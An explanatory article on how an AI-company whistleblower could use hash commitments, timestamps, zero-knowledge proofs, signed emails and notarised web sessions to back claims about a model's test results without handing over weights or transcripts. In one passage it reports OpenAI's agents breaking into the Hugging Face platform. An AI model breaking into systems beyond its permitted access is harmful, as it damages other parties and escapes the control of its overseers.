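# Cryptographic proofs about AI models in place of handing over weights or data

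## What a whistleblower has to show and what a proof contains

A cryptographic proof about an AI model is a file that lets an outsider check a statement about the model, for instance that it gave a certain answer to a certain question, without receiving the model. Most research on such proofs aims to protect paying customers. A company that sells answers from an expensive model could secretly substitute a cheaper one. The customer could check by rerunning the question on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But anyone who has the weights can run the model, and companies treat them as trade secrets and will not reveal them, as Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues note in *zkComposer* (2026). A proof would let the customer confirm which model produced the answer without seeing its weights.

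For an employee who wants to report a danger at an AI developer, the most convincing evidence would be an artifact, meaning any file the employee might hand over, such as weights, training data, test transcripts or code. Those are also the files the employee is least free to take.

### The trouble with handing over files

A copy of the weights is a complete working model. A regulator who had one could repeat the developer's tests, but a thief who broke into the regulator's computers could take the model and run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. Test transcripts can also be dangerous to hand over, because if a test consists of requests for help with a weapon, the transcripts contain any help the model gave.

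*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, argues against a law that would protect every disclosure. Under such a law, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring one person with access to them, and an employee could lawfully publish details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

American law therefore gives whistleblowers little room to disclose trade secrets. An employee who wrongfully discloses one risks a lawsuit and criminal charges, and technology companies often have their staff sign broad confidentiality agreements. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity from trade-secret liability to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or independent safety evaluators,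 or disclosures about dangers that break no law.

Removing sensitive details from material before sharing it may not protect the person who shares it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, a similar dispute could arise over a zero-knowledge proof, which is in effect a very thorough way of removing details. The proof can keep weights and transcripts secret, but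 the fact it establishes may still be confidential, and an employer may object to that alone.

### Why a regulator may want more than someone's word

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, an employee would need only to have raised a concern in good faith, not to prove that the company broke the law, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Good faith may save the employee's job, but it gives an official little to act on when the company denies the allegation.

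The official usually cannot check for themselves. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, argues that under voluntary oversight a developer shares what it wants and hides the rest. Its main example is the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI disclosed only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so writes as an advocate, but the dismissals support the narrower point that outsiders have the company's account and the researchers' account, and little basis for choosing between them.

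The European Union's AI Office runs a tool through which people can anonymously report suspected violations of the EU's AI Act, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a review by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Anonymity makes the sender safer from retaliation, but it leaves the office with no job title or track record by which to judge the report, so the office has to rely on the evidence that came with it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because they work only if someone who knows of a violation is willing to report it. Evidence that can be checked without trusting the sender would ease a different problem, which is that someone may report a violation and nobody can tell whether to believe them.

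### An engineer and two test results

The running example is fictional. A developer states in a published safety report that its model answered 4 of 200 hazardous requests and refused the rest. An engineer at the company saw an internal run of the same test in which the model answered 62. The engineer also believes that the company deployed a later version that was worse than the one in the report.

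The gap is too large to be due to chance. A model that answers 2% of such requests would answer about 4 in a run of 200, and rarely more than 8 or 9. But there are innocent explanations. Someone may have deliberately switched off the safety filters for the internal run, used an early version from before safety training, or counted partial answers that the published report left out. Both numbers can be true if they come from different versions or settings, so the engineer has to show which model produced the 62 and how, as well as the number.

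The difference could matter legally in California. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about such risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The law covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, according to the statute's text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). If the 200 requests concern harm on that scale, the engineer has a suspected violation to report, and a confidential report to an official would probably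 fall under the federal immunity.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns any file, from one line of text to terabytes of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two that do would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts by the best general method, too many for any computer.

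A hash can be used to make a commitment, a published value that should fix some data without revealing it. Opening the commitment means revealing the data later so that others can check it against the published value.

- *Binding*: whoever made the commitment cannot later open it to different data.
- *Hiding*: nobody can work out the data from the published value.

A plain hash is binding, but it does not always hide the value it commits to. If the engineer had published the hash of the bare number 62, anyone could have hashed every number from 0 to 200 and seen which one matched. Practical schemes therefore mix in a random value before hashing.

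All such guarantees rest on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and this can change. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

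The maker of a commitment must at some point open it to use it as evidence, which reveals the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it.

*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example. A short program takes two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the sum. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and gets the output 5 and a proof that the program ran correctly. The prover, who makes the proof, must have the secret numbers, but the verifier, who checks it, does not need them. The statement is the public claim that this program, given two secret numbers, produced 5. The witness is the secret data that makes the statement true, here 2 and 3. After checking the proof, the verifier knows that the output was 5 but cannot tell whether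 the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Cryptographers ask three things of such a system:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover has a witness, an honestly made proof passes the check.
- *Soundness*: a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. No two even whole numbers add to 5, so nobody should be able to make a valid proof that two secret even numbers do.
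- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the witness.

Trail of Bits lists 6 and 4,294,967,295 as a third pair of numbers that gives 5 in the toy program. The program stores each number in 32 bits, so a sum that passes the largest storable value wraps round to zero and continues from there, which brings this pair to 5. A verifier who took the proof to be about ordinary addition would be mistaken, even though nothing is wrong with the cryptography, because the proof covers the program as written. Trail of Bits accordingly describes zero-knowledge systems as moving trust to compilers, programming languages and proof systems rather than removing it.

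A more basic limitation is that a proof that certain numbers exist may tell people nothing new. Everyone already knows, for example, that some pair of numbers adds to 5. The proof becomes informative if the prover first commits to a pair and then proves that *the numbers inside this commitment* add to 5, because the statement is then about two particular numbers that the prover can no longer swap for others.

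The same step makes proofs about AI models possible. The proof has to show that the weights inside a particular commitment give a certain answer to a question, which ties the claim to one fixed model. Showing only that some set of weights gives that answer is worthless as evidence, because anyone can build a model that gives any answer they like. In the setup that Sanjaya and colleagues describe, the statement consists of the public question and answer, and the witness consists of the weights and some intermediate values that help with the calculation. The verifier also knows the model's architecture, the plan of its layers. A proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input is called a proof of inference.

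A commitment is only a string of characters and doesn't contain a company's name. The engineer therefore needs an anchored commitment, one that a trustworthy record ties to a named, deployed model.

### What the engineer might claim

The accusation "The company misled the public about its model" combines several claims that need different evidence. The table lists these claims separately. An evaluation attestation is a set of proofs, or one combined proof, that a committed model got a stated score on a test. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about which program it ran.

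| Kind of claim | In the engineer's case | Tool that could address it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record exists | A file with the 62-of-200 result existed by a certain date | Hash commitment with a timestamp | Whether the contents are true, or the engineer made them up |
| A record is genuine | An email or web page reporting the 62 came from the company's own systems | Signed email or authenticated web session | Whether its writer had the facts right |
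| A model gave one output | The model answered one particular hazardous request | Proof of inference | How typical the answer is, and whose model it was |
| A model got a score | The model answered 62 of the 200 | Evaluation attestation, or a test run inside a secure enclave | Whether the test and its grading measure the danger |
| A model was trained in some way | The later version went through further training that weakened its refusals | Proof covering the training computation, or a spot check that reruns parts of it | Whether training took place that the records leave out |
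| The deployed model is the tested one | The version that customers use is the one that scored 62 | Anchored commitment, with proofs or enclave signatures on live answers | Answers that nobody checked |
| A required test was never run | The company skipped a test that its own policy demands before release | None directly; a search of a log, if the log is complete | Whether the log is complete |

An employee can often support a claim about records with a file or an email. Supporting a claim about an output or a score requires running a computation on the weights, which the employee may not be able to access. A claim about records can be enough for an official with the power to demand documents. The official may only need to know that a genuine test log from a certain week exists and contradicts the published figure, and can then demand the log from the company. A journalist, or anyone else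 without that power, would gain much more from a proven score.

Baker and colleagues point out in their work on treaties that checking whether a model scores below some threshold on a test does not show whether the threshold addresses the worry behind the rule. That requires a separate analysis. Even with a perfect attestation that a model scored 62 out of 200, people could still argue about whether those 62 answers would help anyone do harm.

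### Omissions and motives

The last row has no tool of its own because in every zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows knowledge of a secret input on which a public program gives the stated result. The requests, weights and answers from a test can serve as that input, but a test that never took place leaves none. To establish that it never happened, one would have to go through everything the company did and find no such test.

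If the log were complete, a computation could settle this, since a prover can show that no entry in a committed list matches a description. But no calculation on the list can show that the company left nothing out. Baker and colleagues build their whole scheme around this division, separating the computing work that a party declares from the work it doesn't. For declared work, they look at ways to check that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that test results are correct. To rule out undeclared work, verifiers would have to account for the use of all known data centres and search for hidden ones, with means such as power sensors, network taps, interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The best evidence of an omission may well come from a person who was in a position to know.

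In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had published a policy in May under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, one of them loss of control over the model. Forlini reports that none of its major releases since then had come with the tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The watchdog needed no cryptography, because anyone can read the published documents and see that the tiers are missing. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI assessed loss of control internally without publishing the result, and an employee who believed that the company had done no such assessment would have no computation to point to.

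A company can refute the charge that it never ran a test more easily than its accuser can prove it. The company needs to produce only one run, with a commitment that predates the complaint. If it could easily do this but stays silent, a regulator has some reason for suspicion, though far from proof.

Motives are even harder to prove. Suppose the engineer has an email in which a manager asks a colleague to leave the 62 out of the report. A tool for authenticating email could show that the message came from the company's mail system and that nobody has altered it since, but not why the manager wrote it. The manager may have wanted to hide a danger or may have thought the run was faulty. To decide which, a regulator or court would have to read the rest of the correspondence and question the people involved.

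## Hash commitments: fixing evidence now and revealing it later

The easiest claim for the engineer to support is that a record exists. The 62-of-200 log can stay on the company's servers while the engineer takes only a hash of it. If the log is disclosed later, anyone with the hash can check whether the file has changed. An independent date on the hash also shows that the log existed before the dispute began.

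### Making and opening a commitment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the evidence, *m*, in a fixed format and keep the exact file.
2. Generate a salt, *r*, which is a long random value, for instance 256 bits.
3. Compute *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), the hash of the salt followed by the evidence, and publish *c*.
4. Get an independent timestamp for *c*.
5. To open the commitment, hand over *r* and *m*. The recipient hashes them and compares the result with *c*.

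The format matters because a hash depends on a file's bytes, not its meaning. Some programs write a new date into a document every time they save it, so a copy that looks identical may no longer match the original hash.

The salt stops people from guessing the evidence, as they easily could if the number 62 were hashed alone. A more detailed statement can still be guessed without a salt. If it gives one of 201 possible scores, a date in the past year and one of 50 model versions, there are 365 × 50 × 201, or about 3.7 million, possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Tests that publish only hashes of their answers have the same weakness. With a secret 256-bit salt, checking one of those possibilities would mean trying up to 2<sup>256</sup> salts.

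The salt also protects a whistleblower from their employer. A complete test log is too long for a stranger to guess, but the company has the log and can hash every file on its servers. If the engineer published an unsalted hash, the company could find the matching file and look up who had opened it.

The salt should have a fixed length. CommitProof, a small commercial service, hashes the text, a colon and the salt, in that order (*Commit reveal scheme*). If salts in such a scheme could have any length and contain colons, a commitment to "62 of 200:draft:x7" could be opened either as "62 of 200" with the salt "draft:x7" or as "62 of 200:draft" with the salt "x7". Whoever made the commitment could then choose which text to reveal.

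### Proving the date

The date has to come from someone else, because the engineer could write any date into the file. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes one way to get it. The engineer sends *c* to a timestamping authority, an organisation that runs an accurate clock and holds a signing key. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back, without ever seeing the log. Anyone can check the signature later, but they have to trust that the authority did not backdate the timestamp and that nobody stole the key.

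A public ledger such as Bitcoin's removes the need to trust one organisation. Thousands of computers hold copies of it, and changing an old block would mean redoing the computing work behind every block since. *CIP-0190*, a specification for hash records on the Cardano blockchain, words the claim as "this content existed on or before this block". To save fees, the OpenTimestamps system combines many people's hashes into one and records only that one on Bitcoin. The design studio CW&T uses it to date the registration of numbered cards. According to CW&T's *How to verify a record*, anyone can check a registration with generic software even if the studio and its website no longer exist. Bitcoin's block times can be off by an hour or two, which would rarely matter to a whistleblower.

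A timestamp shows only that the file existed by the date it gives. To show that the commitment is no older than a certain day, the engineer can include in *m* something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of a Bitcoin block mined that day.

A timestamp also does not establish who made the commitment. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous now and prove authorship later can include their name in *m*, where the salt hides it. But paying for the timestamp may reveal who they are. CommitProof charges 3 ada, the Cardano currency, for each proof, and all payments go to one public address, so anyone can see which wallet each payment came from.

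Signed timestamps may be more fragile than hashes. Most timestamp authorities sign with older methods that the new post-quantum standards are meant to replace, and anyone who could forge those signatures could backdate a document. After finding the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided to move their own systems to the new standards several years earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

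The outlook for hashes is better. One of the post-quantum standards builds its signatures entirely from the SHA-2 or SHA-3 hash functions, so a serious break of those functions would damage it too, and the two companies say their findings leave the standards intact. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using the model Claude Mythos Preview to search for mathematical flaws. The model sped up known attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function, by less than a factor of ten, and the article reports no attack on SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or SHA-3. Even after a tenfold speed-up, an attack on SHA-256 would still take about 2<sup>125</sup> attempts. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson expects language models not to break this branch of cryptography, though he wrote that in July, before the December announcement.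 A cautious engineer can commit with both SHA-256 and SHA-3 and get both kinds of timestamp.

### Opening one transcript out of 10,000

Suppose the company's testers saved 10,000 transcripts, and the engineer wants to be able to show a few without revealing the rest. A single hash of the whole collection would not allow this, because opening it means handing over everything. The engineer could publish 10,000 separate commitments, totaling 320,000 bytes. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, makes the same selective disclosure possible with one published hash of 32 bytes.

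To build the tree, the engineer gives each transcript its own salt and hashes the two together. These 10,000 hashes are the leaves, and the engineer adds blank leaves to bring the total to 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>). The engineer then hashes the leaves in pairs to get 8,192 hashes, and hashes those in pairs to get 4,096. After 14 rounds, a single hash remains, called the root, which the engineer publishes and timestamps.

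To open transcript 4,017, the engineer hands over the transcript, its salt, its position and 14 hashes. The official hashes the salt and transcript to get the leaf, then hashes the leaf with its neighbour, the result with the next neighbour up, and so on. After 14 steps, the result should match the published root. The 14 hashes take up 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, and a collection twice as large would need only one more hash. The engineer cannot swap in a different transcript without finding two inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

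Each transcript needs its own salt because opening one transcript reveals the leaf hash of its neighbour. Models often refuse requests in stock phrases, so if transcript 4,018 were a well-known test question followed by a refusal, and had no salt, an outsider could guess the text and confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the leaf.

The engineer still chooses which transcripts to open, and could pick the worst ones. To prevent this, nocherry, a commit-and-reveal service, is designed to use a public source of random numbers to pick the items after the commitment. Suppose the engineer commits to all 200 answers from the hazardous-request test, each with a grade, and has falsely graded 58 harmless ones as harmful. If random numbers pick 20 answers to open, the chance that the sample includes none of the 58 is less than one in a thousand. But the engineer has to say beforehand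 which day's random numbers will count, or they could wait for a convenient draw. The method also cannot detect transcripts that the engineer invented and then graded correctly.

### What a hash of the weights identifies

Hashing a model's weights takes little compute. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, and a processor that hashes a gigabyte per second can hash them all in a little over half an hour. If a test log includes the hash of the weights used, it ties the result of 62 to one file. If the company later gives a regulator a different file and says that file produced the result, the hashes won't match.

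Hashes will also fail to match for harmless reasons. Changing one bit out of 16 trillion gives an unrelated hash, although no user would notice the difference in the model. Developers split large models across many files, called shards, and saving the same numbers in 100 shards instead of 50 changes the hash of every file. Quantisation, which replaces the model's floating-point numbers with low-bit integers, makes a copy that is cheaper to run and answers most questions in much the same way, but its hash is unrelated to the original's.

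A match is therefore strong evidence that two files are the same, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that two models behave differently. A company could avoid a match by resaving the file. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to hash each named block of weights separately, in a fixed number format, and to combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. Resharding would then leave the root unchanged. If the company had retrained part of the model, the tree would show which blocks had changed, but quantisation would still change every hash.

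Two runs of the same file can also give very different test results, because the developer may have added hidden instructions, switched off an output filter, or made the model's word selection more random. The engineer's log therefore needs to record those settings along with the hash. Proofs of inference also start from a commitment to the weights, but they then prove what those weights computed.

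### Anthropic's ledger of security flaws

A large working example comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99% had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They printed 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They add in a footnote that the hashes don't show what the files contain, and that the files "could be empty".

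In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of such commitments. A day later the Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, counted up to 1,611 entries. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries and counted 5,087 disclosed findings in 680 open-source projects. As Coopersmith pointed out, "disclosed" means that Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, not that the public can read about it.

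Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a document about one flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies that the document is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with sorted fields, no spaces between elements and one standard character encoding. The fields include the project, the place in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings. Another field holds the SHA-256 hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic commits to that file without including it. None of the listed fields is a salt. The descriptions are long enough to make guessing the document impractical, but a salt would remove the need to rely on their length.

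An entry opens in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and, as a rule, the full document for checking against the hash |

The last stage should soon come earlier. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made partly because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaws.

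Anthropic's rule is to keep every hash on the list and mark the entry if it retracts the finding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates in the November ledger. The rule lets outsiders see how many findings Anthropic retracted but not why, because an entry that Anthropic withdraws before opening it shows only its hash and date.

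The ledger's dates are its weak point. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's commitment date to "be proved". The more careful November version says that the date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day anyone computed the hash or added it to the list. An outsider can be sure only that an entry existed by the time someone outside the company saved a copy of the page.

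This could affect a dispute about credit. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 opened entries in which the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic may have discovered those flaws before or after the fixes, and a date from its own records cannot settle which. Anthropic could solve this problem for future entries by getting an outside timestamp on every version of the ledger.

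Critics object that unopened hashes prove nothing, and an unopened entry could be the hash of a worthless report. So the security expert Schneier (2026) was right about these entries when he complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Once Anthropic opens an entry, anyone can download the document, check that its hash matches the published one, and read the software's code to see whether the flaw is real. Each entry that passes these checks is good evidence for its own claim, regardless of what the other entries contain.

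Outsiders have also checked whether commitments are opened on time. In June, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted ten findings still closed after the 90-day window, as he reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He also noticed that the ledger left out the one catalogued flaw Anthropic had named in April. That flaw was on the dashboard by November. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the listed reveal dates did not match the days the details appeared. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these checks on the public list.

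The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so checking its entries one by one cannot show what it leaves out. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier's website, compares Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel" and asks how often the model raised false alarms. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and the ledger has no hashes for the ones that Anthropic discarded.

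### How a commitment can mislead

Even when each commitment is binding, a dishonest person can commit to many versions and open only the convenient one. To appear to have known the test result in advance, they could prepare and timestamp 201 files, one for each possible score. When the true score came out, they would open the matching file and not mention the other 200. The defence is to put all of one's commitments on a single numbered list, so that others can count the unopened ones. Anthropic's ledger does this for the findings it includes. This defence is hard to apply to an anonymous person, who can always start another list.

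Accidents can also make a commitment useless. If the engineer loses the salt, nobody can open the commitment. If the company's software compresses the log, converts it to another format or adds a line at the end, the hash no longer matches, and the engineer cannot recover the original log from the hash. A company that routinely deletes test data after a few months could also destroy the evidence.

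The most serious limitation is that people can commit to a false document as easily as to a true one. The engineer could invent a test log with 62 harmful answers, commit to it, timestamp it and open it a year later, and every check would pass. Nora Foundation's *Cryptographic Hashing*, a textbook chapter, says, "Hashing alone proves nothing; signed hashes prove something." A signature from the company's own systems, or finding the log in the company's possession, would connect the log to the company.

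### When the original stays inside the company

Suppose the engineer computes a salted hash of the finished log at work, writes down the hash and the salt, and gets the hash timestamped from home. The log never leaves the building. Months later, the engineer gives the hash, the salt, the timestamp and the log's location to an official who can demand documents. The official orders the company to produce the file, then hashes it with the salt.

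If the result matches, the official knows that the company's file is identical to the one the engineer saw, and that it existed before the complaint. The company can no longer plausibly say that the engineer made up the log, because the log came from the company. It could still claim that the engineer planted the file on its servers, and the official would then check backups and access records. The 62 may also still have an innocent explanation, such as filters that someone had switched off for the run, but the official can now check this in a file that nobody has altered.

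Without a hash, the official could still have demanded the log, but a company that wanted to hide the 62 could have edited it first, and the official would have had only the engineer's memory to check it against. Editing the log is much riskier if the company knows that someone may hold a hash of the original.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. The company may have changed the number, or it may have moved its logs to a new storage system that rewrote every file. The official can ask for older backups and check each one against the hash. If the company says the log is gone, the hash proves only that the engineer once hashed something. To reduce these risks, the engineer should choose a file that is no longer changing and commit separately to its most important parts.

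Some engineers will already have a usable hash, because many companies keep code and small result files in Git, which labels every saved version with a hash of its contents and history. An engineer needs to copy down only the 40-character label to identify the version later. Git normally uses SHA-1, and researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so the label is weaker evidence than a SHA-256 hash. The label also has no salt, so the engineer should give it to a lawyer or an official in confidence and not publish it.

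All of this carries some risk for the engineer. The company may record which commands its staff run, and it could treat even a random-looking string as confidential information taken without permission. Still, taking 64 characters that reveal nothing about the log is much easier to defend than taking a copy of 200 conversations about weapons.

### Hash-matched copies in court

American federal courts already accept hashes to authenticate copies of data. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has covered data copied from a device, storage medium or file. Judicature's *How two new rules for self authentication will save you time* quotes the rule, which lets a party authenticate the copy through "a process of digital identification" and a certificate from a qualified person. In practice, the process is usually hashing. The rule applies when the copy's hash matches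 the original's, and it largely removes the need to pay a technical expert to testify at trial, as JD Supra explains.

The certificate must do more than state that the hashes match. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* says it must set out the certifier's qualifications, the process they followed and the substance of what they would say as a witness. The other side must also receive reasonable written notice, along with the evidence and the certificate, before anyone uses them in court.

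A companion rule, 902(13), covers records generated by an electronic system if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. According to the committee note in *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the rule is a way to authenticate such records without calling a witness. A timestamp from an authority or a public ledger would probably qualify.

If the company produced the log, a forensic examiner could hash it, compare the result with the engineer's commitment and certify the match. The certificate would establish that the file is the same one, but the company could still argue that the log is irrelevant or that its contents are wrong. A case under SB 53 would probably go to California's courts, which have their own rules of evidence. In any court, the engineer's hash has little value without the log, because the judge has no document to admit.

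## Signed emails and web sessions as proof that a record is genuine

A hash cannot show where the 62-of-200 log came from. For that, the engineer needs a signature from the company's own computers. Few companies sign their test logs, but their mail servers usually sign outgoing email, and their websites prove their identity to every visitor. Cryptographers have found ways to use both signed emails and web sessions as evidence.

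### What a mail server signs

The email standard, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), is meant to stop spammers from impersonating other people's domains. The company's mail server holds a private signing key, and the matching public key is published in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public address book. For each outgoing message, the server puts a hash of the body in a header, then signs the main headers, which normally include the sender, recipient, subject and body hash. Anyone with the message can look up the public key and check the signature. If someone changes 62 to 26 in the body, the check fails.

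Journalists already use these signatures as evidence. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2021) describes how WikiLeaks used them to authenticate emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman in 2016. Readers could check the messages against public keys belonging to Google and Microsoft without trusting WikiLeaks. The Associated Press later released a tool for such checks.

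If a manager emails the 62 to an outside contractor, the contractor's copy carries a signature that anyone can check. An email between two colleagues may not carry one, because DKIM is meant for mail that leaves the domain. The engineer cannot fix this by forwarding the email to an official, because the server would sign the forwarded message as a new one from the engineer's account, including any changes the engineer had made to the text.

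### Hiding the rest of the email

To check a DKIM signature, the official normally needs the whole message, including every name in it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the signature is valid while revealing only chosen parts of the message. Londhe, Gupta and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (2026). The public statement is the mail server's public key, a text pattern and the words the pattern picks out. The witness is the full email and its signature. The contractor could reveal the company's domain, the date and the sentence about the 62, and hide the rest.

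The pattern has to specify where the words appear as well as what they are. Otherwise someone could write "from: head of safety" in the body of their own email and pass it off as the sender line. Checking a complicated pattern inside a proof is slow if the proof has to cover every possible way of matching it. Londhe and colleagues instead let the prover find the match with ordinary software, and the proof confirms only that each step of that match follows the pattern's rules. On 64-byte test inputs, this made proving two to six times faster than with the previous method.

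They tested two proof systems on a recent Apple laptop, with emails of up to about 6 kilobytes:

| | Groth16 | UltraHonk |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a proof | 6.9–33 seconds | 3.8–15.1 seconds |
| Time to check it | 0.19 seconds | 1.7–5.8 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes | 14,080 bytes |
| Trusted setup | Yes | No |

In a trusted setup, someone generates the system's public values and must then destroy the secrets used to make them. Anyone who kept those secrets could forge proofs. A company disputing an accusation would certainly ask who ran the setup, so UltraHonk's larger proofs seem acceptable.

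Most of the computation goes into hashing the email, and hiding text adds less than 2% to the size of the calculation. For long emails, the prover can hash the beginning outside the proof, which cut proving time by 39% when that part made up three quarters of the body. But Londhe and colleagues describe the resulting partial hash as public, so the company could hash the openings of all the emails it holds and find the one that matches. It could also search its mail for the revealed sentence. The company may therefore still learn the names that the proof hides from the official.

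A valid proof can mislead in two ways. First, it can leave out context. The words "the model answered 62 of 200" may come from a sentence that begins "The contractor wrongly claims that". The official can see the pattern that selects the revealed text, and can prevent this by insisting on one that reveals the whole paragraph. Second, it can hide the sender. Any employee can email the number 62 to a private address, and the company's server will sign the email. If the proof reveals only the sender's domain, it shows that somebody at the company wrote the sentence, but that person may be the accuser.

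### When old signatures stop counting

Companies typically replace their DKIM keys every 6 to 24 months. Once the old public key is no longer in DNS, the official needs a trustworthy copy of it, because a forger could make a new key pair and claim that it used to belong to the company. The DNSSEC extension lets domains sign their DNS records, which would authenticate a saved copy, but most major email providers do not support it. The contractor can reduce the problem by having an independent party record the key while it is still in use.

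Some cryptographers want old email signatures to stop working as proof. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's designers, calls its usefulness for authenticating leaks an unintended flaw, and Specter and colleagues point out that it helps thieves and blackmailers. Under their KeyForge proposal, a mail server would publish its signing keys after allowing enough time for messages to be delivered. Anyone could then forge an email from that period, so a signature would no longer convince a third party. KeyForge signs faster than ordinary DKIM with 2,048-bit RSA keys and uses 42% less bandwidth per message.

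If companies adopted KeyForge, a whistleblower who found a year-old email could not prove that it was genuine. Someone who had timestamped a hash of the signed email before the signing keys were published could still prove it, because only the server could have made the signature at that time. A stronger variant, KeyForge+, would prevent this too by letting recipients request forged emails addressed to themselves.

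### Adding a witness to a web session

Suppose the 62 appears on a results page on the company's website. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, lets the engineer's browser confirm that it is talking to the company's server. But as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, TLS does not sign the data it carries. The browser and the server share a secret key for the session, and either can use it to produce a page that looks valid. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), by the developers of TLSNotary, an open-source tool that tackles this problem, therefore considers a recording of the session no better than a screenshot.

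TLSNotary adds a witness, called a notary, to the connection:

1. The user's computer and the notary set up the connection to the server together. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate something jointly without showing each other their inputs. Each gets only a share of the session key.
2. The server sends the page in encrypted form, and the user commits to it. Without the full key, the user cannot have forged it.
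3. The user can now read the page, but the notary cannot. The notary signs a statement that the session was genuine, together with commitments to what the two sides sent.
4. Later, the user reveals chosen parts of the page, and anyone can check them against the notary's statement.

The notary has to take part in the session. If the engineer read the page last month and the company has since deleted it, nobody can notarise it now, whereas an old email already has its signature.

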